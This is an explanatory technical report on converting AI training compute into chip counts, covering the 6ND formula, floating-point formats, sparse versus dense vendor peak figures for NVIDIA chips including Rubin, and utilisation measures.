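# Number formats and peak-FLOP conventions in converting AI training compute to chip counts

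## From training operations to chip-hours

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while a developer trains an AI model. Outsiders can often estimate it, because it depends mostly on the size of the model and the amount of text in its training data. Hardware is counted differently, as the number of chips of a given type that a developer owns or rents. An analyst who has an estimate of the operations and a declared stock of chips will want to know whether those chips could have done that much arithmetic in the time available.

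Both figures are hard to establish. In *AI chips*, a collection of open databases, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates chip sales from financial reports and company disclosures, and the geographic spread of chips from customs records. A company may also use hardware it doesn't own. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, reported the US government's statement that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, had bought systems with NVIDIA's export-controlled Blackwell chips and also rented time on foreign clouds. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* added technical evidence, from the published weights of six models, that four Chinese companies had access to such chips.

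Proposals for arms-control-style inspection depend on the same comparison. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors log the power draw of a developer's chips. If a declared job runs more slowly than it should, or the chips draw more power than the job needs, the chips may also be doing undeclared work. To know how fast the job should run, inspectors have to convert its operations into chip time.

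### Operations and speeds

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. Chip makers usually state speed in TFLOP/s (10^12 operations per second). Many writers use "FLOPs" for the work and "FLOPS" for the speed, so the two are easy to confuse. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, gives work as speed multiplied by time. The NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip, has a top speed of 989 TFLOP/s in the BF16 format, so in one hour it can perform at most 989 × 10^12 × 3,600 operations, or about 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP.

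Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiply-adds, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. By convention, a multiply-add counts as two FLOP. Chip makers use this convention when they state speeds. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind its database of AI models, uses it for training runs and doubles any figure that a source gives in multiply-adds. An analyst who counts a multiply-add as two FLOP for the chip but one for the training run, or the reverse, will get the chip-hours wrong by a factor of two.

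### Where the 6 in 6ND comes from

The usual estimate for a language model is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. The formula goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and its derivation takes only a few steps.

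To process one token, a model with N parameters multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a sum. Each multiply-add counts as two operations, so the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes 2N FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about 4N FLOP because each layer computes two matrix products instead of one. One product gives the effect of the layer's weights on the error, which the optimiser uses to adjust them. The other gives the effect of the layer's inputs, which the preceding layer needs for its own backward pass. Training therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token.

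The 2:1 ratio has exceptions. Epoch AI found that the ratio is 1:1 for the first layer of a network, since there is no earlier layer to pass a result back to, and that it can reach 3:1 in other layers when batches are very small. Developers sometimes freeze part of a model, leaving those parameters unchanged while they train the rest. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, counts four FLOP per token for a frozen parameter instead of six, because the chip can skip the calculation used to adjust it.

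Kaplan and colleagues deliberately left out the part of the attention computation that grows with passage length. Attention relates each token to the others in the passage, so longer passages require more work per token. Their formulas imply that including this work adds a fraction to the count roughly equal to the passage length divided by twelve times the model's width (the number of values with which it represents each token). For a model 16,000 values wide, that adds about 4% with passages of 8,000 tokens and 68% with passages of 131,000 tokens, which is too much to ignore. Developers have tended to use such long passages for only a small part of training. The JRC checked the formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for which very long texts made up only about 5% of training. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed count gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

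Studies also differ on which parameters they count in N. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, while the later Chinchilla study included them. The choice matters a good deal in small models. With the Kaplan study's 50,257-token vocabulary, a 12-layer model 768 values wide has about 39 million embedding parameters and 85 million others. In a model with 400 billion parameters, embeddings are usually about 1% of the total, so the choice hardly affects a chip count.

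Using the total parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model as N causes a far larger error. In such a model, a router sends each token to only a few of many parallel subnetworks, called experts. The parameters of the other experts are not used for that token, so they add no operations. Both Epoch AI and the JRC therefore count only active parameters, the ones that a single token passes through. For a hypothetical model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 280 billion of them active, trained on 30 trillion tokens, C = 6 × 2.8 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13, or about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Using total parameters would make both this estimate and the number of chips ten times higher.

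### How BF16, FP8 and FP4 store a number

A chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. A floating-point format divides those bits into a sign, an exponent, which sets the number's rough size, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. Adding exponent bits widens the range of numbers the format can represent, and adding mantissa bits reduces the spacing between them. ExMy denotes a format with x exponent bits, y mantissa bits and one sign bit.

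Google developed BF16 (short for "Brain Floating Point") for its own AI chips. It has eight exponent bits, as many as the standard 32-bit format FP32, but only seven mantissa bits. Wang and Kanwar (2019) explain in *BFloat16* that Google chose this split because neural networks had proved much more sensitive to the size of the exponent than to that of the mantissa.

FP8 comes in two versions. In *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*, Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022) proposed E4M3 for weights and activations (the values that pass between layers) and E5M2 for gradients (the correction signals of the backward pass), which need the wider range. In E4M3, they reassigned the bit patterns that normally stand for infinity to ordinary numbers, which raised its largest value from 240 to 448. FP4 has the layout E2M1, which Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues (2023) defined in *OCP Microscaling Formats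 (MX) Specification* for a consortium of chip makers and their customers. It can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

For ordinary (normal) numbers, all four layouts follow the same rule:

value = (−1)^S × 2^(E − bias) × (1 + M / 2^m)

S, E and M are the sign, exponent and mantissa fields read as whole numbers, and m is the number of mantissa bits. The bias is a fixed offset that lets the exponent field represent negative powers.

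Suppose a chip stores 2.7 in E4M3. Since 2.7 = 2^1 × 1.35, the exponent is 1. Adding the bias of 7 gives an exponent field of 8, or 1000 in binary. The three mantissa bits record the remaining 0.35 in eighths. It equals 2.8 eighths, which rounds to 3, or 011. The stored value is therefore 2 × 1.375 = 2.75. The same procedure gives the other rows below.

| Format | Sign, exponent and mantissa bits | Bias | Largest value | 2.7 in bits | Value stored | Error |
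|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 127 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 0 10000000 0101101 | 2.703125 | 0.1% |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1, 4, 3 | 7 | 448 | 0 1000 011 | 2.75 | 1.9% |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1, 5, 2 | 15 | 57,344 | 0 10000 01 | 2.5 | 7.4% |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1, 2, 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 10 1 | 3 | 11.1% |

The largest value E4M3 can represent is 448. When converting a larger number to E4M3, such as 1,000, some software returns 448 and other software returns "not a number". The standard permits both, and *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of test cases for number formats, documents the difference. Training in narrow formats therefore relies on scaling factors, which shift a whole array or a small block of values into the range that the format covers.

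Even then, developers don't run everything in the narrow format. In the scheme of Micikevicius and colleagues, the inputs to a matrix multiplication are in FP8 and the output stays in a wider format. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) classifies such mixed-precision runs by the narrower format, because most of the computation happens there. This is sensible for a chip count, since matrix multiplications make up nearly all of the operations.

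### Why narrower numbers run faster

Hardware multiplies two mantissas much as we do long multiplication on paper, with every digit of one multiplied by every digit of the other. A multiplier's area on the chip therefore grows roughly with the square of the mantissa's width. WikiChip calculates these squares, counting the leading 1 that floating-point formats don't store. FP32 has 24 digits to multiply, which gives 24² = 576 units of area; FP16, the older 16-bit format, gives 11² = 121; and BF16 gives 8² = 64. Wang and Kanwar give similar ratios for actual silicon, putting a BF16 multiplier at about half the size of an FP16 one and an eighth of the size of an FP32 one. The same calculation gives 16 units for E4M3 and 4 for E2M1.

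Each step from BF16 to FP8 to FP4 usually only about doubles speed, although on this reasoning alone it should make room for four times as many multipliers. The JRC gives a doubling per halving of width as the typical figure, and NVIDIA (2022) stated that FP8 on the H100 "halves data storage requirements and doubles throughput" relative to 16-bit formats. The gain is probably smaller than fourfold because multipliers are only part of the machinery. The adders that collect the products stay wide. Google's chips multiply in BF16 but accumulate the sums in FP32, and the H100's FP8 units accumulate in FP16 or FP32. The chip also has to bring the numbers to the multipliers through wires and memories that carry a fixed number of bits per second, so halving the width of each number only doubles how many they can deliver.

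Data movement can affect training speed even when the multiplications stay the same. Google's chips already multiplied in BF16 when Wang and Kanwar's colleagues began storing more of the values in BF16 too. Training sped up by 4% to 47%, depending on the model, with a geometric mean of 13.9%. A format's effect on a real training run can therefore differ a lot from its effect on the chip's peak speed.

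### From FLOP to chips

The conversion also needs the chip's peak speed and its utilisation. The peak is the chip's highest theoretical speed in a given number format, which analysts take from the vendor's data sheet. Epoch AI has collected these figures for more than 180 AI chips. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that the chip delivers as useful work over a whole run. It is always well below 1, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI puts typical values for large runs at 30–50%, and the JRC puts them at 20–60%.

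The amount of work divided by the work that one chip does in an hour gives the chip time:

chip-hours = C / (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600)

chips = chip-hours / hours of the run

Analysts also use this formula in reverse, to estimate compute from hardware. Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, a 2020 image model whose developer disclosed about 2,500 days of chip time on NVIDIA's V100. At a peak of 125 TFLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30%, the training compute is 2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10^12 × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

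Suppose the developer of the invented model above, which took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, trained it in BF16 on H100s at 40% utilisation. Each chip delivers 989 × 0.4, or about 396 TFLOP/s, which is 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP per hour. Dividing 5 × 10^25 by that gives about 35 million chip-hours. A 90-day run lasts 2,160 hours, so it would need about 16,250 chips. That is a realistic cluster size, since Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B, which took somewhat less training compute.

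The length of the run is often unknown, but the analyst can calculate how long a declared stock of chips would have needed. With 10,000 H100s, the run would have taken 146 days, a little longer than the two to four months that the JRC gives as usual for leading models. With 4,000, it would have taken a full year, which would be extraordinary. In that case, either the compute estimate is too high or the developer had more computing power than it declared.

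Smaller gaps between calculated and declared chip counts prove little. The JRC compared two Epoch AI estimates, one from parameters and tokens and the other from hardware, for 23 models whose developers had disclosed the necessary details. The two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. If an analyst calculates 16,250 chips and the developer declares 12,000, the difference is within the method's ordinary error.

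### Which terms depend on a convention

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour, and the length of the run in hours is a fact, even if outsiders don't know it. The other terms all involve some choice.

The analyst must choose which operations to include in C. 6ND counts the passes in which a model learns from its data but not the operations used to produce that data, which are sometimes most of the total. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned from games against itself, and according to the JRC it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only 10^11 to learn from it. The JRC would count those games as training compute, because the program's current state shaped them. It would leave out abandoned experiments, even though they occupied the same chips. A developer may therefore need many more chips than C implies, and even when a stock of chips comfortably covers one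 training run, the analyst can infer little about what else ran on it.

The peak depends on the number format the analyst assumes and which of the vendor's figures they use. NVIDIA's H100 product page lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for BF16, twice the 989 used here, because it gives the sparse peak, which also counts multiplications the chip skips.

Utilisation is the achieved throughput as a fraction of a peak, so its value depends on which peak is used. The formula multiplies utilisation by peak, which gives the achieved throughput, 396 TFLOP/s per chip in the example. This is a physical quantity that doesn't depend on the convention. If a developer publishes its achieved throughput, the analyst can divide the training operations by it directly, without needing a peak. Otherwise, the peak and the utilisation have to come from the same convention, because multiplying a utilisation measured against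 one peak by a different peak gives the wrong throughput.

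## Vendor peak figures and the dense rates behind them

The H100 has a peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s for sparse BF16 and 989 for dense. The sparse figure applies only when half of the values in one of the matrices are zero, which is rare in training. An analyst who combines it with the usual 40% utilisation gets about 8,100 chips in the 90-day example instead of 16,250. Sparsity is probably the most common source of error in using vendor figures, but there are several others, and the usual corrections fail on Rubin, NVIDIA's newest chip.

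### How 2:4 sparsity doubles a peak

To compute each number in the result of a matrix multiplication, the chip multiplies a row of one matrix by a column of the other, value by value, and adds the products. In 2:4 sparsity, software divides the row into groups of four consecutive values and allows at most two in each group to be non-zero.

Take a group of four weights, 0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and −1.2, and the four inputs they multiply, 2, 3, 1 and 4. The full calculation needs four multiplications and gives 1.8 − 0.3 + 0.05 − 4.8 = −3.25. With 2:4 sparsity it goes like this:

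1. Software sets the two smallest weights to zero (this is called pruning), which leaves 0.9, 0, 0 and −1.2.
2. It stores only 0.9 and −1.2, each with a two-bit index that records its place in the group.
3. The chip uses the indices to pick out the matching inputs, 2 and 4.
4. It multiplies and adds those two pairs, 1.8 − 4.8, and gets −3.0.

With 2:4 sparsity, the chip skips two of every four multiplications, which halves the work but makes the result slightly inaccurate. Its tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, still perform the same number of multiplications per clock cycle. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (Qin, 2026) explains that they get through twice the length of the row in that time. The vendor counts the skipped multiplications as done, so the advertised rate doubles.

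Sparsity can at most double the speed. Only one of the two matrices can be sparse, and its groups of four must run along the dimension over which the chip sums the products. The speedup also applies only to the multiplication. If the sparse matrix changes from step to step, the chip has to prune and compress it again each time, which takes extra time.

The peak has to match how the analyst counted operations. 6ND includes every multiplication in a dense model. If a developer trained with 2:4 sparsity, 6ND would also include the skipped multiplications, so the sparse peak would be the right one for the sparse layers. The dense peak is the right one for any other run.

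### What sparsity delivers in practice

Qin timed the main matrix multiplications of two language models with 8 billion parameters on three NVIDIA GPUs. Adding 2:4 sparsity to FP8 made them 1.65 times as fast on an L40S, 1.42 times on an H100 and 1.33 times on an RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell workstation card. For a whole model on an H100, sparsity sped up prompt processing by 27%. *SpenseGPT* (2026) reports speedups of up to two times with large matrices on a B200, but with small ones the sparse version was sometimes slower than the dense one. In *Mind the Approximation* (2026), an image model with 2:4 sparsity ran at 0.8 times its dense speed on an A100 and half on an H100.

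Sparsity also competes with narrower number formats, since sparse BF16 and dense FP8 both nominally run at twice the speed of dense BF16. In Qin's measurements, dense FP8 was faster on all three GPUs, and sparse BF16 had five to sixteen times as much error. Pruning discards half the values, while rounding keeps an approximation of each one. In normally distributed data, the two smallest values by magnitude in every four account for about 13% of the sum of squares, so discarding them causes a relative error of about 36% even if the rest are stored exactly. Rounding all the values causes an error of 0.6% with 8-bit integers and under 12% with 4-bit integers.

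A model can recover from pruning with further training. In FP8, Llama 3.1 8B solved 55% of a sample of school maths problems before pruning and 3% after. A pruned version that other researchers had retrained on 13 billion tokens solved 63%. Few users seem to have thought pruning and retraining worthwhile. In 2026 vLLM and LLM Compressor, two widely used open-source packages for running compressed models, removed support for 2:4 sparsity because hardly anyone used it.

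### Attempts to pretrain with 2:4 sparsity

Retraining a finished model speeds up its later use, but not the original training. To speed up training, the developer has to make one matrix sparse in each multiplication, including the two per layer in the backward pass. This is awkward because the backward pass uses the transposed weight matrix, so the groups of four have to run down the columns of the original matrix instead of along its rows.

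Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Transformer Pre-training with 2:4 Sparsity*, dealt with this by pruning in four-by-four blocks, with exactly two non-zero weights in every row and column. There are 90 such patterns, and their software picks the one that preserves the most total weight magnitude. The set of pruned weights changes during training, and the model learns less well if weights move in and out of it too often. To keep training stable, the team added a penalty that pushes pruned weights towards zero, and switched to dense training for the last sixth of the run.

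They applied the method to the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a transformer's weights, in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Their largest GPT-2 model ended with a validation loss (its prediction error on unseen text) of 2.489, against 2.399 for dense training. It did about as well as the dense model on a set of language tests, scoring 77.1 points to the dense model's 76.5. *ELAS* (2026), which applies 2:4 sparsity to activations instead, reports that the speedup for GPT-2 was at most 1.2. Hu and colleagues also tried a much simpler way to save the same amount of arithmetic, halving the width of the feed-forward layers. On BERT, an older language model, this scored 77.9 points, compared with 77.7 for each of two earlier 2:4 methods, 79.6 for their own method and 79.8 for dense training.

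*S-STE* (2024) attributes the weak accuracy of the earlier methods to abrupt pruning, in which a tiny change in a weight can move it from zero to its full value. It replaces abrupt pruning with a function that shrinks weights gradually to zero, and combines this with 8-bit formats.

In the most ambitious attempt, Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues at Meta (2026, *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond*) pruned weights in the 2:4 pattern and activations in a sparser one called Venom. Their activation function already sets more than 90% of its outputs to zero, so the sparser pattern had fewer nonzero values to remove. They used sparse steps for part of the training and dense steps towards the end. Models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters reached practically the same loss and test scores as dense ones.

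The speedups are less certain, since the team calculated them from timings of individual multiplications. By their calculation, a sparse step runs 2.2 times as fast as a dense one. The smaller model took 30,000 steps of each kind, which gives an overall speedup of 1.37. The paper lists 1.39 for the larger model, but only 10,000 of its 48,000 steps were sparse. At the stated speed, the run would be 1.13 times as fast as 48,000 dense steps, and even if the sparse steps took no time, it would be only 1.26 times as fast. The paper estimates a speedup of 1.2 from 2:4 sparsity alone in a model with 405 billion parameters.

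No developer has publicly reported a large training run with 2:4 sparsity. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes adoption of the technique as "minimal", especially in narrow formats, where the loss of accuracy is worst. If a developer has used it without reporting it, the estimates above suggest that the chip count would change by a factor of perhaps 1.2 to 1.4, well below the factor of two between the sparse and dense peaks. An analyst should therefore start from the dense peak unless the developer reports otherwise.

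### Footnotes

Vendors do not always print the dense peak. NVIDIA's 2022 announcement of the H100 listed dense and sparse speeds in separate columns. Its current H100 page has a single column of mostly sparse figures and marks the formats with sparse figures with an asterisk. A data sheet from NVIDIA (2024) explains the asterisk: "Specifications 1/2 lower without sparsity". The dense BF16 figure, 989, also appears on the current page, but as the sparse peak for TF32, a format for 32-bit data that runs at half the speed of BF16.

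NVIDIA's page for HGX, its boards with eight GPUs, is even harder to read. A small "2" next to a speed marks a dense figure in the table for Rubin and a sparse figure in the table for the previous generation, Blackwell. The dense BF16 peak is 32 PFLOP/s for eight Rubin GPUs and 18 for eight B200s, but the page lists the B200s' sparse figure of 36, which makes the newer board look slower. In FP8, Rubin is 3.9 times as fast when both figures are dense, but only 1.9 times as fast by the listed figures.

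The Blackwell table also mixes conventions. It gives both sparse and dense speeds for FP4, in that order, but only sparse speeds for FP8 and BF16. NVIDIA's data sheet for the DGX B300, a server with eight B300 chips, has the same two footnotes.

Marketing text usually omits the footnotes. NVIDIA's product page for the DGX B300 lists "144 petaFLOPS of inference performance", which is the sparse FP4 figure for all eight GPUs; the dense figure is 108 petaFLOPS. The 2022 announcement described a system of 256 H100s as supplying an exaFLOP (10^18 operations per second) of sparse FP8 compute. The same chips peak at about a quarter of that in dense BF16.

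Comparisons between generations can mix sparse and dense peaks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reports that NVIDIA promised five times Blackwell's inference performance and 3.5 times its training performance at Rubin's launch. The fivefold inference figure compares Rubin's sparse 50 PFLOP/s with Blackwell's dense 10 PFLOP/s. It would be 2.5 if both rates were sparse. The training figure compares two dense rates.

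Journalists make similar mistakes. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists FP8 speeds of 4.5 PFLOP/s for the B200 and 10 PFLOP/s for the B300, but NVIDIA's own sheet gives the two chips the same FP8 speed. The 4.5 figure is dense, and the 10 is almost certainly sparse.

### Dies, packages, boards and racks

The unit of hardware behind a figure also varies. A B200 has two dies (separate pieces of silicon) in one package, which NVIDIA counts as one GPU. A "superchip" contains two of these GPUs and a CPU, an HGX board has eight GPUs, and an NVL72 rack has 72. NVIDIA lists 360 PFLOP/s in BF16 with sparsity for the GB200 NVL72 rack. Dividing by 72 gives 5 PFLOP/s per GPU, and halving that to remove the effect of sparsity gives a dense peak of 2.5 PFLOP/s.

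NVIDIA has changed how it counts the GPUs in a rack. It announced the Rubin rack as "NVL144", counting dies, and later returned to "NVL72", counting the same rack's 72 packages. Dividing the rack's speed by 144 gives the speed of one die, which is half the speed of a package.

The name "H100 NVL" has also changed meaning. In a data sheet from NVIDIA (2023), it means a pair of cards with 188 GB of memory and a sparse BF16 peak of 3,958 TFLOP/s. On NVIDIA's current page, it means a single card with 94 GB and a sparse BF16 peak of 1,671 TFLOP/s. If a developer declares 1,000 H100 NVLs, an analyst needs to know whether the developer means pairs or single cards.

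NVIDIA now publishes specifications for a whole data centre. It lists a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs at 2 ZFLOP/s (2 × 10^21 operations per second) for FP4 inference. That is 50 PFLOP/s per GPU, so this figure is sparse too.

The same GPU can have more than one dense peak. A B200 has a peak of 2.25 PFLOP/s in BF16 on an HGX board and 2.5 PFLOP/s in the GB200 rack, a difference of 11%. The rack version probably runs at a higher clock speed.

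### Boost clocks

A chip's peak is its number of processing blocks, times the operations each block performs per clock cycle, times the number of cycles per second. NVIDIA broke down the increase from the A100 to the H100 this way. The H100 has 132 blocks (streaming multiprocessors, or SMs), 22% more than the A100's 108. Each block performs twice as many operations per cycle in the same format, and the clock is about 1.3 times as fast. Multiplying these increases gives 3.2, the ratio of the H100's BF16 peak to the A100's.

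For the last of the three, vendors use the boost clock, the highest speed the chip is meant to run at. A chip under heavy load may have to slow down to stay within its power limit, so part of the gap between peak and achieved throughput is unrelated to how well the developer's software works.

The plug-in PCIe version of the H100 has 114 blocks, 86% as many as the SXM version, which sits directly on a server board. Its dense BF16 peak is 756 TFLOP/s, only 76% of the SXM version's, so its clock must be about 11% lower. That makes sense, since the card has half the power budget. Analysts who write "H100" without naming a version usually mean the SXM.

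Early figures may also change before a chip ships. In 2022, NVIDIA expected dense BF16 speeds of 1,000 TFLOP/s for the SXM version and 800 for the card. The final figures were 1% and 5% lower.

### Integer TOPS

Vendors state integer speeds in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second, because the operations aren't floating-point. On the H100, the 8-bit integer format INT8 runs at the same rate as FP8, so confusing the two matters little. It matters a lot on other chips, such as the A100, which has a dense INT8 peak of 624 TOPS but no FP8 hardware. The A100's fastest 16-bit rate, the one relevant to training, is half its INT8 peak.

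NVIDIA has since cut back its integer hardware. Eight B200s have a sparse INT8 peak of 72,000 TOPS, compared with 3,000 for eight B300s. A single Rubin GPU has a dense peak of 250 TOPS in INT8 and 17,500 TFLOP/s in FP8, 70 times as much. An analyst who took "8-bit performance" from the INT8 row would conclude that Rubin is slower than an A100.

### The Rubin specification

NVIDIA lists these speeds for one Rubin GPU:

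| Label on NVIDIA's sheet | PFLOP/s | Sparse or dense |
|---|---|---|
| NVFP4 inference | 50 | Sparse |
| NVFP4 training | 35 | Dense |
| FP8/FP6 training | 17.5 | Dense |
| FP16/BF16 | 4 | Dense |

NVFP4 is NVIDIA's version of FP4, in which each block of 16 values shares a scaling factor. The footnotes show that the "inference" and "training" figures differ only in whether they assume sparsity, so inference in NVFP4 without sparsity is also limited to 35 PFLOP/s. The "training" figure is the chip's peak for any training done in NVFP4 and doesn't imply that developers train in that format.

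NVIDIA often quotes the 50-petaflop figure on its own. Its technical description of the chip cites "up to 50 petaflops of NVFP4 performance" without mentioning that this figure is sparse. Before the full breakdown came out, specialists disagreed about what it meant. SemiAnalysis at first took it to be dense, but the firm's later *Another Giant Leap* treated it as sparse and put the dense rate at 33.3 petaflops, close to the 35 that NVIDIA eventually published.

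For earlier chips, an analyst with only one peak figure could work out the others from two rules of thumb. The first is that the sparse peak is twice the dense peak, which Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* states as an equation. The second is that speed doubles each time the width of the format halves.

Neither rule works for Rubin. Its sparse NVFP4 peak is only 1.43 times its dense one, and its FP8 peak is 4.4 times its BF16 peak. Starting from the sparse NVFP4 peak of 50 PFLOP/s, the rules would give dense speeds of 25 PFLOP/s in FP4, 12.5 in FP8 and 6.25 in BF16. The FP4 and FP8 figures are too low and would make a chip count 40% too high. The BF16 figure is too high and would make the count 36% too low, so no single correction to the headline figure will fix all three.

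The sparsity rule had already begun to fail with the B300. As SemiAnalysis points out, NVIDIA raised that chip's dense FP4 speed by 50% over the B200's and left the sparse speed unchanged, so the sparse-to-dense ratio fell from 2 to 1.33. From the B200 in the GB200 rack to Rubin, the dense FP4 peak grew by a factor of 3.5 and the sparse peak by 2.5. NVIDIA seems to have focused on dense speed, which is what programmers use.

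The wide gap between BF16 and FP8 probably has a similar cause. NVIDIA says Rubin's tensor cores do twice as much work per clock cycle because they take in twice the length of a row at a time. Rubin also has 1.4 times as many SMs as the B300 (224 versus 160). Together these changes would make the chip at least 2.8 times as fast. FP8 speed rose by a factor of 3.5, from 5 PFLOP/s in the rack version of the B300 to 17.5. BF16 speed rose by a factor of only 1.6, from 2.5 PFLOP/s to 4, which is little more than the extra SMs alone would give. The doubling per cycle therefore apparently doesn't apply to BF16.

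The training format therefore matters much more on Rubin than on older hardware. An analyst who assumes BF16 for a run that used FP8 misjudges the peak by a factor of two on an H100 and by a factor of 4.4 on Rubin.

### How Rubin's sparsity works

The figure of 50 also relies on a new kind of sparsity. Blackwell's sparse FP4 divides values into groups of eight, each made up of four adjacent pairs, and keeps two whole pairs from each group. This is cruder than the ordinary 2:4 pattern, because keeping a large value also means keeping its neighbour, however small. Qin found that pruning Llama 3.1 8B this way, without retraining, raised its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 7 to 109. Ordinary 2:4 pruning in the same number format, which Blackwell's hardware can't run, would have raised it to 22.

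NVIDIA presented "adaptive sparsity", which replaces the earlier sparsity format on Rubin, at the Hot Chips conference in 2026. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), it uses a 2:4 format that NVIDIA describes as more general than the earlier one. It skips near-zero values in both the attention and feed-forward layers.

In NVIDIA's description of attention, the chip first multiplies two matrices, the queries and the keys, in full. This gives a score for how relevant each token is to each other token. As the chip reads the scores back from its internal memory, it compresses them into the 2:4 form and records which ones it kept. Softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to one, then has only half as many scores to process. Finally, the chip multiplies these weights by a third matrix, the values, as a sparse multiplication. NVIDIA claims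 that softmax and this final multiplication run about twice as fast this way.

Here the zeros arise while the model is running, so no one has to prune and retrain the weights in advance. On older chips, software had to do the compression. When Qin tried this for attention weights, the compression took so long that the whole operation ran at about half its dense speed. Building the compression into the hardware should remove most of that delay.

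It is less clear whether sparsity preserves accuracy. NVIDIA says that most models need no changes or further training, and showed benchmark results in which sparse models scored close to dense ones. It also showed a pair of nearly identical generated images, which ServeTheHome called "just one handpicked data point". In Qin's experiments with similar pruning of attention scores, models often got better at finding information in long texts, but never at maths problems.

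None of this changes the peak for a training estimate. Users turn on adaptive sparsity through a setting in inference software. NVIDIA mentioned compression for both training and inference in its talk, but its specification gives every training speed as dense.

### Dense peaks by chip

The table below gives dense peaks in PFLOP/s for one GPU package. Most figures come from NVIDIA's specifications, divided by the number of GPUs and halved where NVIDIA lists only a sparse figure. "None" means that the chip has no hardware for multiplying in that format. Such a chip can still store weights in the format, but it has to convert them to a wider format before multiplying, so its peak doesn't rise.

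| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | Sparse peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.312 | None | None | Twice the dense peak |
| H100 SXM | 0.989 | 1.979 | None | Twice the dense peak |
| H100 PCIe | 0.756 | 1.513 | None | Twice the dense peak |
| H100 NVL (one 94 GB card) | 0.835 | 1.67 | None | Twice the dense peak |
| B200, HGX board | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 | Twice the dense peak |
| B200, GB200 rack | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | Twice the dense peak |
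| B300, HGX board | 2.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 | Twice in BF16 and FP8, 1.33 times in FP4 |
| B300, GB300 rack | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | Twice in BF16 and FP8, 1.33 times in FP4 |
| Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 1.43 times in FP4, not listed for BF16 or FP8 |

The Rubin figures may still move a little, since NVIDIA marks them as preliminary on its HGX page.

How much faster a new chip is depends heavily on the number format. Rubin has four times the H100's peak in BF16 and almost nine times in FP8, which makes it hard to express a mixed stock of chips as a single number of H100s. The B300 is no faster than the B200 in BF16 or FP8, so an analyst can treat the two as the same chip for a run in either format.

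AMD's GPUs and Meta's in-house MTIA chips also support the 2:4 sparsity pattern, according to *SpenseGPT*. But SemiAnalysis reports that AMD dropped it on the MI355X for the block-scaled formats MXFP8, MXFP6 and MXFP4 to save space on the chip. A speed quoted for that chip in one of those formats is therefore already dense, and halving it would double the estimated chip count. Qualcomm normally quotes dense speeds. An analyst should halve a vendor's figure only after confirming that it is sparse and that the sparse peak is twice the dense one for that chip and format.

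## Utilisation and the peak it is measured against

The standard measure of utilisation in training is model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which Chowdhery and colleagues at Google introduced in their 2022 paper on PaLM, a language model. The PaLM formula, as given in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), starts from the speed at which the model gets through its training data:

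MFU = tokens per second × (6N + 12LdT) / peak FLOP/s

The 12LdT term is the attention work that 6ND leaves out, where L is the number of layers, d the model's width and T the passage length in tokens. Suppose a cluster is training a model with 70 billion parameters, and each H100 processes 900 tokens per second. At 6N, or 4.2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, each chip achieves 378 TFLOP/s, which is 38% of its dense BF16 peak.

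### Recomputation and HFU

MFU counts only the operations that a forward and backward pass require. Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts every operation the chip performs, including any it repeats, and divides by the same peak.

Most of the repeats come from activation recomputation. The backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, and in a large model these can take up more memory than the chips have. The software can instead keep only the input to each layer and recompute the rest when the backward pass reaches that layer. Doing this for the whole model adds a second forward pass, or 2N FLOP per token on top of the usual 6N, so the hardware performs 8ND operations instead of 6ND. MFU leaves out the repeated work because it doesn't train the model any further, so HFU is a third higher than MFU.

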